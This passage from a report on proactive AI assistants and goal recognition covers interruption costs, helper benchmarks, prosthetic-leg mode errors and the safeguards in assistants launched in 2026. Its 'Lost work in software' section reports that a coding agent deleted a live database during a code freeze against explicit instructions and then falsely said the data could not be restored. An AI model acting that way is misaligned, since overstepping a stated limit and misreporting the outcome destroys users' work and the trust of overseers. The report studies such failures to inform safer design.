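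The limit worked better than telling the agents to ask sparingly, which reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16 per cent. Agents also asked better questions when they checked each one against a record of the user's earlier answers. With the same budget, this check reduced the demand on attention by a further 13 per cent. It removed 20 per cent of the least valuable questions but only 5 per cent of the most valuable.

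Two annotators judged which conversation in each pair seemed more tiring, to test whether the cost matched their impressions. When both conversations had the same number of questions, they chose the one with the higher cost 75 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Question length predicted their choices barely better than chance. But the annotators were reading conversations with simulated users, so they didn't experience the interruptions themselves.

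The formula that penalises questions also ignores timing. It gives the same penalty to a question asked while someone is pouring boiling water as to one asked while they wait for the kettle. A robot could combine a budget with breakpoints by keeping a list of questions, removing any that the person's actions answer, and asking the most valuable one when the person reaches a breakpoint.

### Why there is rarely one correct moment

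Even people in the same conversation often disagree about when an assistant should speak. To build PITCH, the test in *When Should AI Chime In?*, researchers had 89 people chat by text in groups of two to four about research or plans for a trip or event. Participants then wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have added. For each message, each group member separately marked the best point to insert it and the range of points they would have accepted, or said that it shouldn't appear at all.

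Participants made 1,091 judgments of 384 messages. Everyone in the group chose the same best point for only 30 per cent of the messages, but for 77 per cent everyone accepted at least one point in common, and this shared range was typically three turns long. Participants could look at each other's choices and reconsider, but they kept their original best point in 85 per cent of the judgments they revisited.

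Some messages had more than one good moment. A suggestion about snacks, for example, could go where the group first mentioned food or where they returned to it much later. A test that accepted only one correct moment would count many welcome messages as errors. An assistant should aim for the range of moments that everyone accepts. For the remaining 23 per cent of messages, no moment suits everyone, so the assistant could send the message privately to the person most likely to want it.

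The researchers then asked 15 language models, in 28 configurations, to place the messages:

| Who chose the moment | Within at least one participant's range | Before anyone's range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, reading the chat live | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| People from outside the group, reading live | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models, with the whole transcript | 92.7% | Almost none |

The models could recognise a good moment once they knew how the conversation went, but when they read it live they tended to speak too soon, and were late only 1 per cent of the time. The outsiders had a similar problem, so part of the difficulty is not knowing what comes next. The models whose reasoning the researchers could inspect based 93 per cent of their decisions to speak only on the message being relevant, and considered whether a later moment might be better in only 0.14 per cent.

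Models in the live test were likely to speak too early because they couldn't reverse a decision to speak. Suppose the acceptable range begins after 25 turns, and at each of those turns a model has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to speak. The chance that it stays silent for all 25 is 0.97²⁵, or about 47 per cent. A robot that reconsiders whether to ask its question several times a second has the same problem, and needs either a very low error rate or a rule that it speaks only at breakpoints.

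The participants judged the messages afterwards, when they could see the whole conversation, and a real message might have changed what people said next. They also judged each message separately, so PITCH can't show how people would feel about repeated interruptions.

Unlike the models in this test, a kitchen robot can predict some of what comes next from the person's remaining plan. If the person has just filled the kettle, they will probably switch it on and then wait for it to boil. The robot can hold its question until they are waiting.

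## Testing the assistant in shared tasks

A robot can correctly infer that someone is making tea and still pick up the kettle just as they reach for it. Recognition metrics such as accuracy and the convergence point don't capture this error because they measure only the inference of the goal, not the robot's actions. Designers therefore have to test the whole assistant while someone carries out a task.

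Help also changes the evidence the recogniser receives. If the robot fetches the mug, the person never does, so their actions no longer resemble recordings of people working alone. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helper for simulated households that accounts for this. The neural network that suggests possible goals receives only the initial and current states of the home, because help would make the steps in between unlike the network's training data.

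### Measuring help and harm

Each kind of disruption needs its own measure:

| Effect | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Steps that both took, and steps that undid the other's work | Both fetch a mug, and one puts theirs back: two wasted steps |
| Interruption | Number of interruptions, seconds spent on each, and the resumption lag | Answering takes 4 seconds, and finding one's place takes 6 |
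| Derailment | Plans that fail, plans the person has to remake, and the extra steps this takes | The mugs are in the dishwasher, so the person washes one by hand |
| Benefit | Time or steps the person saves compared with working alone | Tea takes 8 steps instead of 12 |
| Overall harm | Share of cases that go worse than they would have without help | 3 mornings out of 10 |

The last measure matters because an assistant that helps on average can still do harm in some cases. If a robot saves someone 4 steps on each of seven mornings and adds 6 on each of the other three, it saves an average of 1 step per morning but makes 30 per cent of mornings worse.

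Studies of household helpers often report *speedup*, which is the number of steps a person needs to do a task alone divided by the number needed with help, minus 1. Averaging speedup across tasks favours the helper. Suppose two tasks each take a person 20 steps alone. Help cuts one to 10 steps, a speedup of 1, and lengthens the other to 40, a speedup of −0.5. The average speedup is 0.25, although the two tasks together now take 50 steps instead of 40. A designer should therefore also report the total number of steps.

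### When people rarely need help

Suppose a cook needs help at 5 per cent of moments. The assistant offers it at 90 per cent of those moments, but also at 10 per cent of the rest. In 1,000 moments, the cook needs help 50 times and gets 45 offers. The assistant also makes 95 offers in the 950 moments when the cook doesn't need help. So only 45 of its 140 offers, or 32 per cent, are needed.

Better detection would hardly raise the share of useful offers. Even if the assistant caught all 50 moments, only 34 per cent of its offers would be useful. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent, however, would raise the share to 83 per cent.

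A test with equal numbers of moments for helping and staying silent hides the problem, because 90 per cent of the same assistant's offers would be useful there. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a balanced test for an assistant that joins group conversations when it detects a problem, such as a forgotten deadline. The assistant should speak in 1,622 cases and stay silent in another 1,622. A language model judged whether each message was disruptive, so the scores don't measure how the people in those conversations would have reacted.

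### When people take over from an agent

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people step in while an AI agent is working. Its dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 sessions, in which 20 people each did 20 tasks on websites with an agent they could pause or override. On ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves. On the ten tasks they chose, the average was 0.9 of 7.0 steps.

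People often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or couldn't operate part of a page. They also stepped in when it went against their preferences. Some hadn't mentioned a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choosing something else. The takeover may then be the agent's first evidence of what the person wants.

The participants fell into four groups. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and took turns with the agent. "Collaborative" users made brief corrections earlier in the task and handed control back. A designer who measures derailment by counting takeovers should allow for these differences, because a hands-off user may put up with a mistake.

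Guo and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict a takeover at each step. The test had 251 steps, and people took over at 37 of them. The counts in this table follow from the published scores:

| Predictor | Steps flagged | Correct flags | Takeovers missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts a takeover | 0 | 0 | 37 | 85.3% |
| Always predicts one | 251 | 37 | 0 | 14.7% |
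| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 21 | 68.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 25 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 29 | 74.1% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 16 | 8 | 29 | 85.3% |

Training raised Gemma's accuracy by 61 percentage points, but only to the level of a predictor that never flags anything. The main improvement was fewer false alarms. Half of the trained model's flags were correct, compared with about a fifth for the commercial models, which newer versions have since replaced. The trained model still missed 29 of the 37 takeovers. The commercial models' main problem was flagging the wrong steps. Guo and colleagues describe them as too conservative, but all three flagged more steps than people took over.

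The test also left out the hands-off users, so takeovers are even rarer among all users than in the test. This would make false alarms a bigger problem in practice.

The researchers then built an agent that asked for the person's input only when it predicted a takeover. Sixteen people used it, and their ratings were 36.8 per cent higher on average than earlier ratings of the original agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the original, so most of the comparison is between different people. People may also have rated the new agent higher just because it asked less often. The researchers could test this by comparing it with an agent that asks equally often but at random moments.

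Takeovers also make success rates harder to interpret. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that Guo and colleagues used to collect their data. In case studies on five websites, people and the agent together completed 95 per cent of tasks, with people taking 15.2 per cent of the steps. The success rate includes any tasks in which people fixed the agent's mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have derailed the task without them.

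### A scripted person

Zhang and colleagues tested their robot, which helps alongside a person or between their steps, on NIABench, a benchmark they released in May 2026. It simulates a kitchen, bedroom, living room and bathroom, with 118 objects. A language model generated 2,000 training episodes, which researchers checked and labelled. Each episode lists the person's steps, and the labels give the best robot action and when to do it. Three quarters of the episodes have one opportunity for the robot to help, a fifth have two, and 5 per cent have none.

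The test consists of seven other tasks, including toasting bread and taking a shower:

| Method | Human steps saved | Tasks completed | Choices matching the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 29.4 | 95.0% | 81.3% |
| Best baseline | 20.1 | 91.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 9.9 | 83.1% | 44.7% |

All the baselines use GPT-4, and the best one uses a prompting method that makes the model read the problem twice. Much stronger models replaced GPT-4 long ago, so the results don't show whether the new method would beat a current model.

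The simulated person follows a fixed script, so they can't hesitate, change their mind or react to the robot. A "non-blocking protocol" also stops the robot from taking objects or space that the person needs, so none of the three scores measures whether the robot would avoid interrupting the person without that rule.

The completion rate is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often the scripted person succeeds alone. If they always do, the robot caused one task in 20 to fail. On the same assumption, plain GPT-4 saved 3 steps in the bedtime task but caused it to fail 29 per cent of the time.

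Matching more labels did not always mean saving more steps. The robot matched 96 per cent of the labels and saved 29 steps when the person was cutting a tomato, but it matched only 67 per cent and saved 37 steps when the person was preparing to work. Zhang and colleagues also tried the robot with real people in two tasks, peeling an apple and clearing a table, but these were demonstrations without measurements.

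### A simulated person who can react

In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020) tested an AI helper with a simulated person who makes a new plan whenever the helper changes something. The helper first watches this person do a household task, such as setting the table, and infers the goal. The two then do the same task together in a different apartment, with a limit of 250 steps.

The most effective helper planned its actions using the person's true goal and avoided steps that the person was about to take. When the same planner was given a random goal, it became counterproductive. It often undid the person's work, and the two came into conflict in 40 per cent of tasks. A helper that acted at random did less harm. It made no significant difference overall, and sometimes helped by opening a cupboard and revealing what was inside.

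Some problems were unrelated to recognition. The helpers sometimes blocked the person's way because they planned which objects to move but not the exact paths that they and the person would take.

In a harder test, each goal combined two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. The simulated person completed 95.4 per cent of these tasks alone, but only 88.6 per cent with the best of the helpers that had to infer the goal. That helper's average speedup was still 0.21, so it would have looked useful if judged on speed alone.

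*NOPA* continues this work with a helper that must infer the person's goal while helping. The helper keeps up to 20 guesses, each with a goal and a predicted plan, and discards a guess when the person does something the predicted plan doesn't include. It then chooses the subgoal that best balances the steps it would probably save the person against the helper's own effort and any extra changes to the home. If the helper knows the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it hands the plates to the person. If it picks up a fork that turns out to be unnecessary, it puts the fork back.

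Another useful measure is the number of unnecessary changes the helper makes. When the researchers removed the part of the program that returns objects, the helper made 11.2 per cent more such changes and its speedup fell slightly.

A helper that knew the true goal gave a speedup of 1.29, which would cut a 100-step task to about 44 steps. Of the helpers that didn't know the goal, *NOPA*'s was the fastest. Another helper didn't try to recognise the person's goal and instead chose the most common subgoal across randomly selected goals. Its speedup was low.

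In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to make these inferences quickly. Training rewards a model for suggesting goals that make the person's actions likely, so nobody has to label the true goals. In the tests, a helper does worse if it infers the goal too late, when there is little left to help with, or if it guesses wrong early and works towards the wrong goal until it changes course.

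### Replacing the simulated person with real people

In *Watch-And-Help*, 12 people also worked with three of the helpers, in 90 trials. The helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated person, but the one with a random goal completed more tasks with real people. The simulated person could keep fighting the helper over the same object until time ran out. Real people noticed the conflict and did another part of the task first.

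Ten people took part in a similar trial for *NOPA*. The ranking again stayed the same, and the helper performed about as well with people as with the simulated person. But the comparison used only ten tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

These results suggest that a simulated partner is good enough for choosing between helpers, but less reliable for estimating how much harm they do. It can exaggerate harm, as it did with the random-goal helper. It can also understate harm if, like the actor in the tests by Shen and colleagues, it immediately notices and uses everything the helper does. It also doesn't measure how annoying an interruption is or how long a person then takes to find their place in a recipe.

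A scripted partner can't adapt, but it is useful for quickly checking whether an action would break a known plan. Only real people can show how much of their attention the assistant's help takes and whether they want it. The setting of these tests with people also matters. People in *Watch-And-Help* did assigned tasks by choosing actions from an on-screen menu, whereas the developers in the JetBrains study did their own work.

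### When people are faster but prefer less help

In shared control, a person and a robot steer the same machine, so the person feels unwanted help immediately. In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa described *blending*, which predicts the person's goal and mixes their joystick movements with the robot's. The robot contributes more as its confidence in the prediction increases. Javdani and colleagues compared blending with their belief-weighted method, which starts to help before it has identified the goal.

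Ten people used both methods to pick up objects with a robot arm. They were faster with belief weighting and moved the joystick less, but tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (belief weighting). With so few people, this preference could be due to chance, but they also felt significantly less in control with belief weighting. One person disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own". Some people let the robot do most of the work and corrected it when necessary, while those who preferred blending often pushed against its movements.

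In the food task, participants also tried steering without help and letting the robot do everything. The fully automatic robot was the fastest, but on average people ranked it below unaided steering. This difference could also be due to chance. The automatic robot chose which piece of food to pick up, and one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Javdani and colleagues think people preferred belief weighting to blending here because it took over the tedious job of turning the fork, which blending left to them.

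The box-wrapping task shows why a test needs several measures. One robot stamped the boxes in a fixed order without trying to recognise what the person was doing. This took 58.6 seconds on average, compared with 65.9 for the belief-weighted robot. But people spent more time waiting for the fixed-order robot, and 12 of 26 collided with it, while nobody collided with the belief-weighted robot.

Some of this harm was hard to see in the averages. The robot that committed to one goal spent only 0.44 per cent of the average trial within 8 centimetres of the person's hand, yet 8 of the 26 people had a collision with it. People who had a collision gave lower ratings, and once the researchers accounted for collisions, the choice of method made no significant difference to the ratings.

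The main benefit in the joystick trial by Fu and colleagues was that people spent less time steering. Measuring only total time would have missed this. A rival system, CASPER, took longer because people had to override its wrong guesses until it found the right goal. Participants said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

### A trial with four conditions

To find out where an assistant's benefits and harms come from, a designer needs at least four conditions:

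1. **No help.** The person works alone.
2. **Help without recognition.** The robot does only what suits every candidate goal, such as boiling the kettle.
3. **Help with the true goal.** Someone tells the robot what the person wants before they start.
4. **The full system.** The robot has to infer the goal.

Suppose a trial in the kitchen gives these results:

| Condition | Steps the person takes | Plans the robot derails |
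|---|---|---|
| No help | 12.0 | None |
| Help without recognition | 10.5 | 2% |
| Help with the true goal | 7.5 | 3% |
| Full system | 9.0 | 9% |

The full system saves 3 steps, but the robot could save half of those without recognising anything. Perfect goal recognition would save another 1.5 steps. Inferring the wrong goal causes about 6 of the 9 percentage points of derailment. The other 3 remain even when the robot knows the goal, so the designer should look for their cause in how the robot predicts the remaining plan, checks its actions or times them. For example, a robot that knows the person wants tea may still put away the pot.

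Published trials with people often leave out at least one of these conditions. Puig and colleagues paired their simulated person with a helper that knew the true goal, but did not test that helper with real people. *GOMA* (2024), which studied a household assistant that can communicate, is a useful model for the design. Each of its participants did five trials in random order, including one alone and one with an assistant that ignored the person's goal. In the kitchen trial, each person should try all four conditions in random order, without knowing which version of the robot they are working with. The tasks should include long periods when the person needs no help, so that false alarms are as common as they would be in daily life.

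The designer also needs to allow for chance when counting the cases that the robot made worse. People don't take exactly the same number of steps every time, so even a robot that had no effect would seem to slow them down in about half of the comparisons where the step counts differ. Having each person work alone twice would show how much their performance varies naturally.

Detecting rare harm requires a larger trial than measuring an average time saving. If the robot ruins 5 per cent of tasks, a trial of 20 independent sessions has a 36 per cent chance of including no ruined tasks. As with tests of the recogniser, reducing that chance to about 5 per cent takes 59 sessions.

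## Where recognition errors endanger people or their work

A wrong inference does no harm by itself. If a robot thinks a person is making tea when they want soup, the mistake doesn't affect the soup unless the robot acts on it. Lasting harm usually follows when the robot does act, the person can't see or stop the action in time, and nobody can undo the effect.

Suppose a cook strains stock into a bowl, leaves it beside the sink and goes to answer the door. A robot infers that the cook was draining vegetables and that the bowl holds waste water. The cook can tell the robot to stop if they see it reach for the bowl, but if it empties the bowl while they are at the door, replacing the stock takes another four hours.

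A designer can estimate how often a robot's wrong guesses will cause lasting losses. If the robot acts 200 times a month, 10 per cent of its actions rest on a wrong guess, the person fails to stop half of those, and 5 per cent of those that go ahead are irreversible, it will cause 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 lasting losses a month. Halving any of the three proportions halves the losses, so a designer who can't improve the recogniser can still make the robot safer by having it move more slowly or choose actions that are easy to reverse. The designer should measure the last proportion only on the mistaken actions that people failed to stop, because a mistake that nobody notices for an hour is usually harder to undo.

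### Errors that seem to confirm themselves

An assistant's action can change what a person does next, and the recogniser may then treat the changed behaviour as evidence that its prediction was right. Suppose a robot estimates a probability of 0.75 that a person is making tea and 0.25 that they are making coffee, and clears away the coffee to make room for the tea things. The person wanted coffee, but settles for tea because it is there.

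The robot expects someone who wants tea to pick up a tea bag next 80 per cent of the time, and someone who wants coffee to do so 5 per cent of the time. When the person picks one up, the robot's estimate of the probability that they want tea rises to 0.98. But both percentages assume that tea and coffee are available. If the coffee is gone, perhaps 60 per cent of people who wanted coffee would take a tea bag, and the estimate would rise only to 0.80.

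The mistake can also affect later mornings. The robot's original counts were 50 teas, 30 coffees and 20 soups. Suppose that over the next 100 drinks the person wants the same mix but settles for tea on 15 of the 30 occasions when they wanted coffee. The combined counts are then 115 teas, 45 coffees and 40 soups, so the prior for tea rises from 0.5 to 0.575. This makes the robot more likely to lay out tea, which gives the person more occasions to settle for it.

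Treating the robot's actions as interventions, as Goldman and colleagues do, corrects the calculation for a single morning. For the long-term counts, the robot can leave out any choice the person made after the robot changed what was available. But if it helps every morning, it will have no choices left to count, so it may sometimes have to hold back to learn what the person would do alone.

In a second kind of loop, the person abandons a correct plan because they trust the assistant more than themselves, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. For example, a baker sees the robot bring baking powder, assumes they have misremembered the recipe and adds the powder to dough that already has yeast. The robot then sees the baker use the powder, as it had guessed they would.

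Always deferring to an assistant can be a bad policy even when the assistant is usually right. Suppose the baker's next step is correct 95 per cent of the time, the robot's suggestion is correct 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The baker is right and the robot wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 per cent of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 per cent. A baker who always gave way would abandon nearly five correct steps for every mistake the robot caught. The robot can reduce this risk by giving a reason the baker can check, such as its estimate of which recipe line the baker has reached.

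### Prosthetic legs

The motor in a powered prosthetic knee must behave differently on level ground, ramps and stairs. A recogniser infers which of these *locomotion modes* the user intends, often from sensors in the leg and electrical signals from the user's muscles. It must do this within a step or so, and the user's balance depends on the result.

To study the effect of recognition errors, Zhang, Liu and Huang deliberately made the controller of a powered knee use the wrong mode while five able-bodied people and four people with above-knee amputations wore it. According to *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a review of the field, the effect on balance depended heavily on when in the step the error occurred and how much it changed the mechanical work the knee did. Some errors affected neither measured stability nor how stable people felt, according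 to another review, *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*.

Recognisers most commonly confuse ramps with level ground, but this is often one of the mildest errors because the two modes are similar. Confusing level ground with a downward staircase is much more dangerous. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* separates errors during a change of activity from errors while the activity stays the same. Errors during a change, such as at the top of a staircase, can be especially destabilising, and recognisers make them at a much higher rate. Errors while the activity stays the same are harder for users to anticipate and frustrate them more.

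Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety. Published accuracies range from 75 to 99 per cent. If a prosthetic leg makes one decision per stride and its user takes 2,000 strides a day on it, 99 per cent accuracy means 20 errors a day. A leg that makes 30 errors a day, all of them confusing ramps with level ground, could be safer than one that makes 20, if one of those 20 happens at the top of the stairs. Zhang, Liu and Huang proposed separately counting the "critical errors" that threaten balance.

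A system can also recognise a change correctly but too late. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* reports average recognition delays of 300 to 1,000 milliseconds when the wearer of a hip exoskeleton changed terrain, long enough for the device to start giving the wrong assistance. The exoskeleton's passive joints make an immediate fall less likely, but over long use the mismatch can make walking more tiring and increase the risk of falling.

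Measuring these delays is difficult. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* used changes of terrain that the researchers marked by hand, so their reaction time added errors. When they widened the transition period to cover four gait events before each mark and five after it, error rates fell for every participant. They concluded that some apparent recognition errors were marking errors. A wider period could also count late answers as correct, so a safety test needs precise timing from sensors.

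Performance can also change between sessions because muscle signals vary. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* describes a recogniser that adjusts to these changes while someone wears the prosthetic leg. It was about as accurate as a fixed recogniser at first, and it quickly recovered its accuracy when the signals changed. The researchers also measured how unstable people felt, which is closer than accuracy to what matters to the wearer.

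### Steering against the driver

A lane-keeping system uses a camera to follow the road markings and steers the car back if it is about to cross one. The system has to infer whether the driver is leaving the lane on purpose, and the clearest evidence is the indicator. A driver who moves over without signalling to give a cyclist more room can approach the line in the same way as a driver who has fallen asleep.

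The system has little time to tell a sleeping driver from one who is steering around a cyclist. A car half a metre from the line and moving sideways at half a metre per second will reach it in one second. If the system waits for more evidence, it may be too late to help the sleeping driver, but if it acts immediately, it may steer the other driver back towards the cyclist.

Regulators have dealt with this partly by making the system easy to overpower. United Nations Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, limits the force a driver needs to override lane-keeping assistance to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. This helps a driver who has a firm grip on the wheel, but one who isn't expecting the pull must first work out what is happening.

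Drivers can also switch the system off in response. In a 2018 study of cars brought in for servicing, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research and testing body, found that lane-maintenance systems were on in only about half of the cars that had them, while front crash prevention was on in more than nine out of ten. The settings don't show why drivers turned lane maintenance off, but unwanted warnings and steering are a likely reason. A false alarm can therefore do harm long afterwards, when a driver who has switched the system off drifts out of the lane.

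### Lost work in software

A coding agent can destroy someone's work by misunderstanding their plan or by ignoring a plan they have stated. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent made by Replit. By Lemkin's account, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried and succeeded.

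A technical barrier would have been more useful than better plan recognition, which wouldn't have prevented the deletion because Lemkin had told the agent exactly what he wanted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent's false statement about restoring the data was also dangerous because a less persistent user might have given up on data that still existed.

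Another agent failed in a different way that month. A user of Google's Gemini command-line tool described asking it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder apparently failed, but the tool carried on as if the folder existed, and its commands overwrote one file after another. The tool had identified the goal correctly and was trying to follow the instruction, but it was wrong about whether the folder existed.

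An agent can also misread unfinished work. For example, it might mistake a developer's half-finished changes for an error and revert them. If nobody told it to leave those files alone, it hasn't disobeyed an instruction, but it has failed to recognise that the developer is partway through a plan.

| What went wrong | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the plan | It reverts a half-finished change | Leave other people's changes alone, or ask |
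| The agent ignored a stated limit | It deletes a database during a freeze | Remove its access to the live database |
| The agent was wrong about the files | It moves files to a folder that doesn't exist | Check the result of each command before the next |

Before changing the recogniser, investigators should find out which of these happened. A saved copy would limit the damage in all three cases, so it is a good precaution when the cause is hard to predict.

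### Limits on the assistants launched in autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, three large AI companies launched proactive assistants for personal and office work. These assistants can read a person's messages and calendar and do some work without a specific request, so the companies had to decide what the assistants may do unasked.

Users give OpenAI's assistants, called dots, goals and define what they can do on their own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which also describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Users can pause a dot at any time (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). Between conversations, a dot can review connected apps, but its unprompted research is read-only (Southern, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, 2026).

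OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, gives an example in which the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy but requests a refund only once the user approves.

Meta's assistant, Muse, runs on a separate cloud computer for each user. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent never sees the user's real login details, and that everything it does in the outside world must pass through Sentinel, a control system it can't override. Muse can plan a task by itself but starts the work only once the user authorises it, according to Schenck (2026) in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*. Foroudian (2026) notes in *Meta Muse* that actions such as sending emails and making purchases can require approval.

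Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta, acknowledges that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta's staff let early versions run unattended in their own inboxes and calendars, which did not always go as planned. The company expects Sentinel and the other protections to make mistakes rarer and less damaging.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) opened a waitlist for a more limited release, a research preview for paying subscribers in the United States. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) describes an automatic check that looks for leaks of sensitive information in messages and asks the user before important actions. Duet may still misread a conversation or misjudge what is urgent, and either recognition error could lead it to interrupt someone about a matter they have already settled.

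These limits can work even when the assistant has misunderstood the person. A read-only assistant can't delete a draft, whatever it believes about the draft. But the limits mainly restrict types of action, and whether an action is disruptive depends on the person's plan. Even a seemingly harmless action like archiving an email could hide a message that someone had left in view as a reminder to reply. Reading and reporting can't disrupt a plan in this way, but an unnecessary report still takes the person's attention.

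### What safeguards cost

Asking for approval protects people only if they read the requests. Suppose an assistant asks for approval of 50 actions a week, and one of them is a mistake. If reading a request carefully takes 20 seconds, reading them all takes about 17 minutes a week. Someone who gets used to clicking "yes" without reading will save most of that time but miss the mistake. If the assistant asks only about the five actions that nobody could undo, reading the requests takes less than two minutes.

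The assistant also needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI's 2025 agent could sometimes carry on if the user gave no feedback. Carrying on is reasonable for a draft the user can discard, but silence should never count as permission for an irreversible action, because the person may be asleep, or in the next room and still planning to use the stock beside the sink.

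An override must be quick, and the assistant must obey it regardless of its beliefs. If a person says "stop" and the robot only lowers the probability of tea from 0.95 to 0.85, it may keep going. Many commercial prosthetic legs go further and let the user choose the mode by hand. The review of control strategies attributes this to safety concerns. Manual selection makes the leg's behaviour predictable, but the user has to switch modes whenever the terrain requires it.

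A designer can also limit how much the assistant contributes, as Fu and colleagues did with their robot arm, but the assistant then helps less when its inference is correct. Or the designer can merge goals when confusing them does little harm. Some commercial prostheses, for instance, have no separate ramp mode, so they can't select it by mistake.

Stopping is a common response to uncertainty, but it isn't always safe. A robot carrying a pan of boiling water should put it down somewhere stable before stopping, because freezing would block the kitchen and leave the pan in mid-air. The designer therefore has to choose a safe fallback for each stage of an action.

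An assistant can try more without asking if the user can undo its actions. The small open-source coding agent *opendot* saves a snapshot before each action so that the user can reverse it. It flags commands that a snapshot can't reverse, such as those that send data over a network or publish code to a shared project, and asks for confirmation before running them.

Restoring a snapshot to undo an assistant's changes can also erase a person's work. If the assistant changes a file at noon and the developer spends the next hour editing the same project, restoring the noon snapshot removes that hour of work too. An undo system therefore has to separate the assistant's changes from the person's. Even then, it can't reverse what people did in response, such as cancelling a trip because of an email the assistant sent by mistake.

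### Watching less

Safeguards that depend on knowing a person's plan require observing that person, often in private life. A robot that recognises someone's breakfast routine may also learn when they take medicine, how much they drink and who stayed the night. Visitors may not know that it is watching. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* points out that assistants become more useful as they get more and better personal data, which tempts companies to make data controls easier to bypass. It also warns that assistants could create new sets of data about people, with new risks.

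*Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) compares several ways to limit monitoring by assistants that listen to people's conversations. An assistant that is always active never misses a chance to help, but raises the greatest privacy concerns. In an earlier study, an assistant that waited for the user to press a button became active only a fifth as often. But this kind of assistant may start too late, and people don't always know when they need help. A third option is to activate the assistant by rule, for example only during scheduled meetings.

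A button works poorly for preventing disruption because the person would have to know that the assistant was about to get in the way. It also leaves the recogniser with no record of what the person did before pressing it. Zhu and Callison-Burch suggest a rolling buffer, which keeps only a short stretch of recent audio or video. A five-minute buffer would probably cover making tea, but not a stew that the cook started in the morning.

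The robot could instead keep a short record of what the current plan needs, such as "kettle full, mug in use", and delete the images. This would still protect the mug, but the robot would have less material for learning habits, and nobody could replay the images to find out why it made a mistake. The household should decide whether better predictions justify keeping recordings.

Even a short gap in observation can cause errors. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a takeover mode in which the user of the 2025 web agent typed passwords and payment details while the agent took no screenshots. This is better than recording them, but an assistant that doesn't observe the payment may not know whether it went through. It should check the order's status before offering to pay, or it could duplicate the purchase.

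### When doing nothing is the mistake

People also come to harm when an assistant fails to act, so designing it to do very little would avoid most of these problems but create other dangers. A person may take a second dose of medicine because they have forgotten the first, or leave a gas ring on when they go out. A robot that saw this happen and kept quiet to avoid interrupting would fail to protect them.

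Evidence from prosthetic legs supports this objection. In earlier studies, passive prosthetic knees buckled under some people when they stumbled. *A preliminary study of the efficacy of bimodal versus unimodal stumble recovery* reports that a powered knee that responded to the stumble eliminated the buckling, but participants could still get caught on the obstacle when the leg used one of its recovery strategies. The study was preliminary, but it shows that a leg that stays passive isn't automatically the safe choice.

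The rule for weighing help against harm already covers such cases. Suppose the robot suspects that someone is about to take a second dose by mistake. Preventing this would save them 600 minutes in hospital, and a spoken warning would take 1 minute of their time whether or not the robot was right. The warning is worth giving if the probability that the robot is right is above 1/600, or about 0.2 per cent. If the robot took the medicine away instead, and a wrong guess took another 60 minutes of the person's time, the threshold would be (60 + 1) / (600 + 60), or about 9 per cent. At a probability of 2 per cent, the robot should therefore give the warning but leave the medicine where it is.

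This calculation treats each warning separately. If the robot warned at every probability above 0.2 per cent, hundreds of warnings could be false for each one that was right, and the person would soon ignore them or switch them off. Warnings that may recur daily should therefore have a higher threshold. The robot could use a lower threshold for a quiet signal, such as a light beside the pill box, than for speech.

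Some people can't respond to a warning. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that about a third of drivers in crashes caused by unintended drifting were asleep or otherwise incapacitated. A system that steered only after the driver confirmed the mistake would not help these drivers, who need it most. It can instead start with a warning, then steer gently, and intervene more strongly if the driver still doesn't respond. This gives an alert driver time to object, but leaves the system less time to prevent a crash.

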